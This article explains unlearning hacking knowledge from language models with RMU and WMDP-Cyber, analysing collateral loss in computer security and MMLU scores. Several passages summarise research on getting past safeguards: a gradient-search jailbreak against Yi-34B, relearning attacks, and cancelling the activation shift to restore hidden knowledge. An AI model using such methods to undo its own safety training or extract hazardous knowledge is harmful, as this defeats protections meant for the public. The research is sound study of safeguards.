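# Removing Hacking Knowledge from Language Models: What WMDP-Cyber Results Show

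## What it means to remove hacking knowledge, and how removal is tested

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a finished AI model lose some chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text, some of which explains how to break into computers. Researchers have been trying to remove that knowledge, and many of them judge the result with WMDP-Cyber, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hacking.

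Unlearning began as a privacy tool. European data-protection law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and companies wanted a way to undo that data's influence on a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy the most viable use of the technique, because a personal record is a specific, identifiable item. The ability to write an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) draws on many texts, and a model may be able to rebuild it from ordinary programming concepts that nobody wanted to remove. Under the paper's strict definition of success, the model should show none of the knowledge in the texts marked for removal after unlearning, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change.

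### Why remove the knowledge at all

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. The paper introduced the test and a removal method, RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text.

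The researchers tested the idea on Yi-34B, an open model. They worded one biology question and one hacking question so that the original model refused both. An automated attack then searched for a string of nonsense text that would break the refusal when added to the question. The attack succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours of computing. The difference is large, but a test of two questions is only a demonstration.

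This protection holds only if the company keeps the model on its own servers. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on the same hacking texts they had used for the removal, its WMDP-Cyber accuracy came back. Someone who downloads a model can do the same. A company that only sells access can run the unlearning last, after any further training its customers have asked for. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers cannot yet certify that any unlearning method in use has removed knowledge and not just concealed it. So "removed" means only that the knowledge no longer shows up on a test.

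### Questions close to the danger

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. The center's summary for general readers, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a first release of 4,157 questions. The version researchers now use has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) uses all three parts and treats each as a separate target for removal.

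WMDP's questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a manual for building them. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. In computing, the lowest level includes facts like "ransomware is a type of malware", and the highest includes knowing how to attack a power grid. The questions come from the middle level, which includes topics like reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled form. Each question tests a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, something closely related to it, or a component of it. For hacking, Li and colleagues mostly focus on components. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so a model that no longer knows about these components should be worse at helping someone build one. Some components also have peaceful uses, so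 they tried to write questions about those that are mainly offensive.

Removing the middle band of knowledge protects people only if it also removes the dangerous knowledge next to it, which requires the two to be connected inside the model. But the middle band also borders on harmless knowledge, and there is no obvious reason why removing it should affect only the dangerous side.

While writing the questions, experts flagged 122 in biology as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test set. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues did not run this check for cybersecurity, so the claim there that a low score means less help for a real attacker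 rests on the reasoning about components.

A model with a low score on WMDP-Cyber probably lacks the knowledge it would need to assist an attack. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could assist one, since it can know the separate facts and still fail to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

### What counts as success

Each question has four answer choices, and the scoring program counts whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model with no relevant knowledge should score 25%, the average from guessing. Unlearning aims to lower WMDP accuracy to about that level while keeping accuracy on a general exam the same. In Li and colleagues' version of the task, the method trains on related texts and never on the exam questions, so the loss of knowledge has to carry over to unseen questions.

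*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports typical results for Zephyr-7B. Its method steers the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone, so it is unlearning only in a loose sense, but it is scored the same way. WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, and accuracy on the general exam fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. These percentages understate the change because random guessing scores about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from each score gives above-chance accuracy, which is a fairer comparison. It fell from 18.10 points to 1.47 on WMDP-Cyber, a loss of about 92%, and from 33.90 to 33.05 on the general exam, a loss of under 3%.

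There are two complications with the 25% target. One is that some of the questions may be harmless. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them tested nothing dangerous. A perfectly selective method would leave those 20 alone. The model in that experiment began at 58% accuracy, so if it dropped to chance on 108 questions and kept its 58% on the others, it would finish at

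$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

If it had known all 20 harmless answers, the figure would be about 37%. For a weaker model that starts at 43%, like Zephyr-7B above, the same calculation gives roughly 28%. These floors are rough because the sample is small and the ratings are subjective. Still, a score of exactly 25% may mean that the method has removed a little too much.

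The other complication is how the scoring treats refusals. Standard scoring takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so the model cannot refuse to answer. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) let the model write out its reply and count a refusal as a wrong answer. A model they had trained only to refuse then scored 1.9% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part. Forgetting alone cannot explain that score, because a model that had forgotten everything and still answered would be right about a quarter of the time. Scores far below chance indicate that a model is refusing to answer or avoiding the right option, and they provide little evidence of what it knows.

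Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked for free-text answers. A model unlearned with RMU then answered 8.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the original model, so the drop does not depend on the multiple-choice format. But a wrong answer can still contain usable hazardous detail, and at least one of three AI judges found such detail in 13.8% of the unlearned model's replies, compared with 45.0% of the original's.

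### The exam for everything else

The general exam is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled it from practice tests and course questions that students had found free online (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). It has 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 questions per subject. Each question also has four choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

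Researchers use MMLU to detect collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. They usually report one score for the whole exam. *ICCU* pools the questions from all 57 subjects, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses overall MMLU accuracy as a sanity check on general ability. A pooled score is poor at detecting damage close to the target. A model could lose most of its knowledge of computer security with little change in its overall score, because each subject is a small part of the exam. If accuracy on a 100-question subject fell by 40 points, the model would get 40 more of the 14,079 questions wrong, and its overall score would fall by less than a third of a point.

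Li and colleagues looked at four subjects separately. Each domain has an adjacent subject, which is the one closest to the removed knowledge, and a broad subject, which covers the wider discipline around it.

| Removed knowledge | Adjacent subject, with sample topics | Broad subject, with sample topics |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Computer security: cryptography, malware, side channels, fuzzing | College computer science: algorithms, systems, graphs, recursion |
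| WMDP-Bio | Virology: epidemiology, coronaviruses, retroviruses, herpesviruses | College biology: cellular structure, molecular biology, ecology |

The topics are the ones Hendrycks and colleagues list. A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of a computation, such as how long it takes. Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until it fails.

If a model's score falls in computer security but holds in college computer science, the loss is limited to topics near the target. If both scores fall, the method has also damaged the model's general knowledge of computing. Each subject has only 100 questions, so one question is worth a full percentage point, and a shift of two or three points could easily be noise.

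### One bug, two kinds of reader

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a code library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It entered the code in 2012 and became public in April 2014. To check that an encrypted connection was still open, one computer could send the other a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. The faulty code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive those bytes plus whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. Programmers call this a buffer over-read.

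An attacker has to understand that mistake to exploit it, but so do the engineer who reviews the code and the administrator who wonders why the anti-virus software raised no alarm. The sample computer security question that Hendrycks and colleagues print is about why anti-virus software misses the attack. The correct answer is that scanners tend to look for malicious code, whereas a Heartbleed exploit steals secrets without injecting any. A defender would ask this question, and a model would have trouble answering it, except by luck, without some idea of how the attack works.

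Offensive and defensive cyber skills generally overlap. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving defenders better access to AI, pairs writing malware with building security tools, and scouting a target with monitoring one's own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help attackers find and exploit them. Conversely, Barez and colleagues worry that a model that has lost its detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise or avoid similar ones in a new setting.

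Two bodies of knowledge are entangled in a model if removing one also removes the other. This is a stronger claim than saying that two subjects overlap. Lee and colleagues write that in dual-use fields, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications, the hazardous and benign material share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They also found signs of this overlap in a model's activations. When they plotted exam questions in two dimensions according to the activations each one produced, 43% of the virology questions fell in the region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions. This closeness makes entanglement plausible, but a sufficiently precise method might still remove one set of knowledge and leave the other.

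Some researchers doubt that any method can, even in principle, remove the dangerous knowledge in a dual-use topic without also removing harmless knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of deleting all high-school chemistry to stop a model from piecing together something dangerous, which would probably be far too broad.

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, had reservations about removing hacking knowledge in particular. In an appendix on broader impacts, they write that most cybersecurity knowledge can serve both offence and defence. In their example, knowledge of anomaly detection could help an intruder blend in with normal traffic or help a power company notice that something is wrong. They think some biology knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly offensive, and that a model could lose it without much harm to work on countermeasures.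 They conclude that WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber are both useful for measuring hazards, but that WMDP-Bio may be the better tool for reducing them through unlearning.

The appendix gives no measurements to support this judgement about the two fields. The WMDP paper left chemistry out of its unlearning experiments because it was unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the harm to general capabilities, but it still included cybersecurity. Its results and those of later groups can show how much knowledge of computer security and computer science a model loses along with its WMDP-Cyber score. It is harder to determine whether this loss occurs because attack and defence are inseparable inside these models, or because of the exam questions, the training texts or the removal method.

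## How the standard removal method works and why it spreads

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes how a model processes text about hacking rather than deleting particular facts. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for example in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, and several newer methods are modifications of it. Its formula has one term for forgetting and one for keeping knowledge. Neither term specifies which knowledge is dangerous, which probably causes some of the collateral damage.

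### The algorithm

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. RMU corrupts these numbers at one early layer when the text is about hacking, and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

Training starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that will change. The researcher picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random list of numbers between 0 and 1, as long as an activation, then rescales it to length 1. This is the direction $\mathbf{u}$, and it stays the same throughout. Multiplying it by a number $c$ gives a target, $c\mathbf{u}$. The forget loss is the average squared distance between that target and the activations of tokens in the forget set:

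$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ in the changing copy, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage $x_f$. The retain loss is the same kind of average over the retain set, except that it measures the distance from the frozen copy's activations:

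$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training then lowers the weighted sum of the two by many small changes to the model's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The method changes only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. To remove biology and hacking knowledge from the same model, Li and colleagues switched subjects after each update. For Zephyr-7B, they used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

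An example with activations of just two numbers shows how the terms compare. Take $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. With $c = 6.5$ the target is $(3.9, 5.2)$. If a token in a hacking passage has the activation $(1, 2)$, its forget loss is

$$(1 - 3.9)^2 + (2 - 5.2)^2 = 8.41 + 10.24 = 18.65.$$

Now suppose that the same update shifts a token in the retain set by 0.1 in each coordinate. The weighted penalty is

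$$1200 \times (0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 24.$$

So a tiny drift on retained text raises the loss by more than moving the hacking token's activation all the way to the target would lower it. But this penalty applies only to text in the retain set, which in the standard recipe is a collection of Wikipedia articles. Activations on any other text can change without raising the loss. The retain term also has no effect at the first step, because the two copies of the model are still identical and the retain loss is zero. It takes effect only once activations on the retained text have drifted.

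### From a novice to a random direction

The first release of the WMDP paper used a different method, called CUT. It steered activations on hazardous text towards a "novice-like" direction, presumably so that the model would handle the subject as a beginner would. When Li and colleagues analysed CUT, they found that it worked because it made the activations larger, not because of the direction. RMU is the simpler version that replaces the novice direction with a random one and keeps the size of the target, and it performed the same.

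In the two-number example, the activation $(1, 2)$ has a length of about 2.2 and the target has a length of 6.5, so matching the target means nearly tripling the activation's length. In Yi-34B, the activations on forget text grew sharply after about 200 updates. Later layers, which RMU hasn't changed, then receive numbers far outside the range they normally handle.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens in response to each of 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and hacking, and recorded the score of its top choice at each step. After RMU the top scores were generally lower, meaning the model was less confident about what to write next. The researchers also found that as $c$ increased, activations on forget text lined up more closely with $\mathbf{u}$, until nearly all of them pointed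 the same way. At that point the later layers must receive much the same input from a passage about extracting firmware as from one about intercepting network traffic.

This also suggests why the jailbreak on Yi-34B failed. The attack searches for a useful string by estimating how each change of token would affect the output. If the activation ends up near $c\mathbf{u}$ whatever the tokens are, those estimates are close to zero and cannot guide the search. This protects well against this kind of attack but is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which edits only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

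### Three older methods

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains a model to predict the forget text less accurately and to give random responses to it, while a third loss term preserves normal behaviour. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its predictions differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them.

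The three methods compared with RMU struggled to lower the WMDP scores without badly damaging general knowledge. Researchers developed two of them, SCRUB and SSD, for image classifiers, so Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They also cite earlier evidence that SCRUB does poorly without most of the training examples behind the unwanted knowledge. Those examples are normally missing for hacking, since nobody can collect every relevant page from a model's original training data. RMU became the standard method because of its better results, but those results don't show that it removes only the intended knowledge.

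### No natural stopping point

Researchers choose $c$, $\alpha$ and $\ell$ by trying many combinations and comparing the scores, because nothing about hacking determines the right values. Li and colleagues settled on $c = 300$ for both Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, with $\alpha$ at 350 for Yi-34B and 1600 for Mixtral-8x7B. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* also separately tunes which layer is used to compute the loss and which layers are updated. If the score for general knowledge is the MMLU average, a large loss in computer security will barely change the score used in this search.

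Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU's results depend on both $c$ and the layer. Raising $c$ lowered WMDP accuracy faster but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and mostly failed from layer 11 onwards, where activations were already longer than the target. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of each passage's original activation length, which makes later layers usable. At layer 7, it reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 26.5%, compared with 28.8% for RMU, but also reduced MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%.

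*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows the trade-off more starkly on a much simpler task, using RMU to remove some arithmetic skills from a model and keep others. The experiment varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on skills to remove | Accuracy on skills to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.75% | 87.5% |
| 0.000006 | 22.75% | 75.75% |
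| 0.000009 | 3.5% | 52% |
| 0.00001 | 2.5% | 44.25% |
| 0.00002 | 0% | 14% |

Retained skill fell by about 12 points over the first 64 points of forgetting, then by another 24 over the next 19. Different kinds of arithmetic probably share more of a model's internals than hacking and history do, so the sizes of these losses won't carry over to WMDP. But it would be unsurprising if the last stretch towards chance accuracy also did the most damage to retained skill there.

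### Why the effect reaches other text

The forget loss applies to every token in a passage, so in a tutorial on fuzzing, the ordinary words about programs, files and memory get the same target as the instructions for finding a flaw. To satisfy both loss terms, the three edited layers must respond to some feature that separates the hacking texts from Wikipedia. That feature could be the offensive purpose of the text, but it could equally be the jargon, the presence of code, or the general subject of computer security, since any of these would give a low loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with Wikipedia as the retain set, RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain."

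In practice, the cue seems fairly crude. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once something in a prompt triggers it, RMU also distorts the activations of all the tokens that follow. A question that is only partly about hacking may therefore be fully affected if a triggering word comes early.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured this reaction directly. They replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with a name for the COVID-19 virus that is common in the biology forget set. The correct answer stayed in place, so the questions should have become slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B's score did rise from 58.4% to 59.8%. The RMU version's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, its accuracy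 fell from 31.8 points to 22.3, a 30% loss caused by one irrelevant term. The model still had the knowledge, because it could use it when the term was absent. Larger values of $c$ made the drop worse.

The researchers then repeated the test with phrases taken from the WMDP forget sets, choosing those most similar in meaning to the documents they came from. RMU's accuracy was 57.0% on the unaltered exam, 52.7% with two-word phrases, and 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases. Part of that decline may come from putting a long, odd string among the answers. But in a separate comparison of two-word phrases, the ones closest to the subject of their document lowered accuracy more than the others, which fits the idea that the phrases act as triggers.

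Other removal methods have the same problem, and RMU may be one of the milder cases. The same paper tested methods based on preference optimisation, which train a model to treat the forget text as a bad answer. A model trained with one of them, NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, scored 55.8% on the normal exam and 29.4%, barely above guessing, when the virus name appeared.

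Another of the paper's experiments suggests that RMU's effect has little to do with the content of the subjects it removes. Dang, Hoang and colleagues took a model that had unlearned both biology and hacking. They used data made from the hacking forget set to compute the average difference between this model's activations and the original model's, then cancelled that difference out. WMDP-Cyber accuracy rose from 28.6% to 39.8%, against 44.3% before unlearning. Although the correction was computed from hacking data, it also restored almost all of the WMDP-Bio accuracy, which rose from 28.0% to 61.2%, against 64.5% before unlearning.

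This should not have worked if RMU had removed the biology and hacking knowledge separately. It makes more sense if most of that knowledge was still in the weights, hidden by similar distortions. Part of the similarity may come from how RMU draws its directions. All the numbers in $\mathbf{u}$ are positive, so even two independent draws point in similar directions. When $\mathbf{u}$ has many numbers, the cosine between two draws is close to $\tfrac{1}{4} / \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.75$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

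*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that much of the push lies along the main directions in which a model's activations vary, and argues that this makes the removal easy to reverse. Those directions presumably carry information that the model uses for many kinds of text. Pushing along them might therefore also help the damage spread, though this is a guess.

There is evidence that the effect has limits. Li and colleagues tracked the size of Yi-34B's activations on ordinary biology and computing texts that were not used in the training. These activations stayed roughly the same size as in the original model, while those on forget text grew sharply. So RMU does not scramble everything related to computers. But the computing texts came from searches for terms like "data structures" and "operating systems", so they provide little evidence about text on defensive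 security, where side effects seem most likely.

A defender's question, like the one about Heartbleed in MMLU, can use the same vocabulary and cover the same subject as an exploit tutorial. If RMU is triggered by those features, the model will answer badly even if it still has the relevant knowledge. This is still an inference for hacking, because the clearest measurement used the name of a virus and the test with longer phrases drew on both the biology and hacking texts. A direct test would add hacking terms to unrelated computer science questions, reword security questions to avoid those terms, and check which scores changed.

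## How far computer security and computer science accuracy fell

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and compared their scores before and after. The models lost most of their ability to answer WMDP-Cyber questions, as intended. Their accuracy also fell a great deal in the closely related subject of computer security, but little or not at all in the broader subject of college computer science.

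| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing earns about 25%.

Yi-34B's score in computer security fell from 84%, about the same as GPT-4's 84.5%, to 46% after RMU. Zephyr-7B, which is about a fifth the size of Yi-34B, scored 65% without RMU.

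Zephyr-7B lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, Yi-34B lost 84% and Mixtral-8x7B lost 79%. On computer security questions, they lost 50%, 64% and 40%, respectively. On college computer science questions, Zephyr-7B lost 4% and Yi-34B lost 16%, while Mixtral-8x7B gained slightly.

Zephyr-7B's drop from 65% to 45% in computer security could mean that it got somewhat worse at every question, or that it guessed on some and answered the rest as well as before. If it guessed on half the questions, getting 25% of those right, and kept its 65% accuracy on the other half, it would score 45%. RMU's sensitivity to keywords makes the second explanation plausible, but only question-by-question results could confirm it.

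None of the models fell to the chance level of 25% on WMDP-Cyber. If about 20 in every 128 questions are harmless, as the raters for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* judged, a method that removed all the harmful knowledge and nothing else would leave the three models at about 28.0%, 28.9% and 29.2%. The actual scores were 28.2%, 29.0% and 30.8%. The match is probably a coincidence, because a method that lowered accuracy this much on ordinary security questions is unlikely to have preserved it on exactly the harmless questions about hacking.

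### How the loss disappears in the average

Across all of MMLU, the three models lost only 1 to 2 points. Zephyr-7B fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, or about 140 more wrong answers out of 14,079 questions. Of these, 20 were in computer security and one was in college computer science. The other 120 or so were in the remaining 55 subjects, including virology, where accuracy also fell sharply.

Yi-34B lost the most accuracy in computer security, but its 38 extra wrong answers lower a score pooled over all questions by only 0.27 points, or 0.67 points if each subject has equal weight. A drop in computer security accuracy from 84% to the level of random guessing would have lowered the pooled score by 0.42 points.

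MMLU scores for the same unmodified model can differ by more than that. Li and colleagues reported 58.5% for the original Zephyr-7B in the first release of their paper and 58.1% in the later one, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports 58.90%. These differences presumably come from the testing software or the wording of the prompts. A model could therefore lose an entire subject and still have an MMLU score within the range reported for the original.

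Some researchers still publish only the average MMLU score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper from November, says its MMLU evaluation focuses on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but its main results give one MMLU score per model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, scored the neighbouring subjects separately and found that RMU made Llama-3.1-8B lose 27.9% of its accuracy on computer security, virology and college biology combined.

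### Which changes are too large to be luck

The questions in a subject are a small sample of all the questions an examiner could have asked, so a different set would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Both computing subjects have 100 questions, which fits the whole-number scores of the open models. For Zephyr-7B's original 65% in computer security, the standard error is

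$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. For its later score of 45%, it is 5.0 points. The change between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{4.8^2 + 5.0^2} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}.$$

The 20-point fall is 2.9 times as large. Luck alone would produce a change of that size, in either direction, less than once in 200 tries. The same calculation for the other results gives:

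| Model | Subject | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Computer security | −20 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Yi-34B | Computer security | −38 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Computer security | −22 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | College computer science | −1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Yi-34B | College computer science | −6 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | College computer science | +3 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

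Statisticians commonly require a ratio of about 2 before they treat a change as real. All three drops in computer security accuracy are well above that threshold, and all the changes in college computer science are well below it.

This method probably overstates the uncertainty, because each model answered the same 100 questions both times. An unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. A more precise test would count how many answers changed in each direction, but those counts can't be worked out from the published scores. They could change how to interpret Yi-34B's six-point fall in college computer science. If six correct answers became wrong and nothing else changed, luck would produce a result this one-sided only about once in 32 tries. If 20 answers became wrong and 14 became right, luck could easily explain the fall.

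The steady scores in college computer science also don't rule out a loss. With 100 questions, a fall must reach about 14 points to be twice its standard error. Yi-34B's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 8. Across the three models, the number of correct answers went from 177 out of 300 to 173, so a large loss in all of them is unlikely, but a loss of a few points is quite possible. The exam covers topics like algorithms and recursion, so it is at best indirect evidence of whether a model can still write or review code.

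### CUT and the older methods

The first release of the WMDP paper used CUT, RMU's predecessor, and tested the three older methods on Zephyr-7B. Its version of WMDP-Cyber had 2,225 questions instead of 1,987, so the scores in that column aren't strictly comparable with the RMU results.

| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
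| Zephyr-7B, untouched | 42.9 | 63 | 50 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 38.2 | 50 | 45 | 45.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 37.3 | 62 | 49 | 51.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 34.0 | 55 | 38 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 24.9 | 50 | 47 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, untouched | 45.8 | 84 | 67 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 29.2 | 46 | 52 | 69.0 |

The three older methods removed less hacking knowledge than CUT and did more damage overall. Of the three, SSD lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy the most, by about 9 points, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 17 points. CUT lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 18 points and MMLU accuracy by only 1.5. LLMU also reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in a conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00.

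The methods rank differently on computer security alone, where SCRUB lost one point, SSD eight and CUT 13. SCRUB's overall MMLU score fell by 6.6 points, or more than 900 questions. Most of that damage was outside the two computing subjects, so looking only at those subjects can make SCRUB seem more precise than it was. The summary table in the same release gives SCRUB somewhat higher scores on both tests, 38.4% on WMDP-Cyber and 53.7% on MMLU, which would mean less forgetting and less general damage. LLMU lost 13 points in security, the same as CUT, but its WMDP-Cyber score fell only about a quarter as much. SSD lost more accuracy in college computer science than in computer security, though with 100 questions in each subject, that difference could be noise.

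So the loss in security accuracy for each point of WMDP-Cyber accuracy removed varies with the method, and a method that damages a model broadly can remove security knowledge without removing much hacking knowledge. But none of the older methods brought WMDP-Cyber accuracy close to chance, so their results can't show whether a method could remove as much hacking knowledge as CUT did and still preserve security knowledge.

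Changing from CUT to RMU did not solve the problem. Yi-34B's accuracy in computer security fell from 84% to 46% under both methods. Zephyr-7B ended at 50% under CUT and 45% under RMU, a difference well within the sampling error. Li and colleagues concluded from the CUT results that the method removed too much, including introductory knowledge of computer security.

The loss in college computer science appears to have shrunk more. Yi-34B lost 15 points there under CUT and 6 under RMU, but part of this difference comes from the starting scores. The unmodified model scored 67% in the first release and 63% in the later one. After unlearning, it scored 52% with CUT and 57% with RMU, a difference of only five points. The 15-point loss is 2.2 times its standard error and is probably real, but it would have been 11 points, or about 1.6 times the standard error, if Yi-34B had started from the later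 baseline. The evidence that RMU does less damage to general computing knowledge than CUT is therefore weak. Yi-34B's score fell under both methods, which is some reason to think that it did lose a little of that knowledge.

### Two subjects removed at once

Li and colleagues removed biology and hacking knowledge from the same copy of each model, so every score above reflects both removals. Some of the loss in computer security could come from training on the biology texts. The two removals probably affected each other, because both changed the same three layers, and in Dang and colleagues' experiment, cancelling the distortion computed from hacking data also restored most of the biology score.

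Still, the hacking texts are the more likely cause of most of the security loss, because they share vocabulary with computer security and the biology papers mostly don't. Chemistry was not a target for removal, so if removing two subjects at once had badly damaged technical knowledge in general, accuracy on the chemistry part of WMDP should have fallen a long way too. Under CUT, however, it fell by about four points in both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

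The clean way to settle this would be to unlearn biology alone, hacking alone and both together, each time from the same model with the same settings. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the cyber part of WMDP, but its scores for RMU on Zephyr-7B match the 2024 results in all four columns, so they are probably the joint-removal figures repeated rather than a new hacking-only experiment.

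In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed hacking knowledge alone from two models, with very different results. Using RMU and the WMDP hacking texts, computer security accuracy went from 66.0% to 64.3% in Mistral-7B but ended at 25.0%, the level of guessing, in Llama-3-8B. The Llama result shows that a model can lose its security knowledge without the use of biology texts, but the small drop in Mistral makes it harder to say how much of the 2024 loss hacking texts alone would have caused.

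In another experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove professional and international law from Zephyr-7B while trying to keep jurisprudence, a neighbouring subject. Accuracy on the target subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The model lost 74% of its above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence, more than any of the three models lost in computer security. When they removed economics instead and tried to keep econometrics, accuracy in econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

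Law isn't divided into attack and defence as cybersecurity is, yet accuracy in the neighbouring subject fell at least as far as it did in computer security. RMU might therefore cause a steep fall in any subject that closely resembles the one it is used to remove, so the fall in computer security doesn't by itself show that knowledge of attack and knowledge of defence are inseparable.

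## Whether the damage is greater than in biology

If knowledge of attack is unusually hard to separate from knowledge of defence, removing hacking knowledge should do more collateral damage than removing dangerous biology knowledge. Li and colleagues leaned towards this view, and their 2024 experiment allows a direct comparison because they removed both kinds of knowledge from the same models with the same method. Removing hacking knowledge did more damage by one reasonable measure and less by another. Few later studies report the scores that could settle the question.

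### The biology scores

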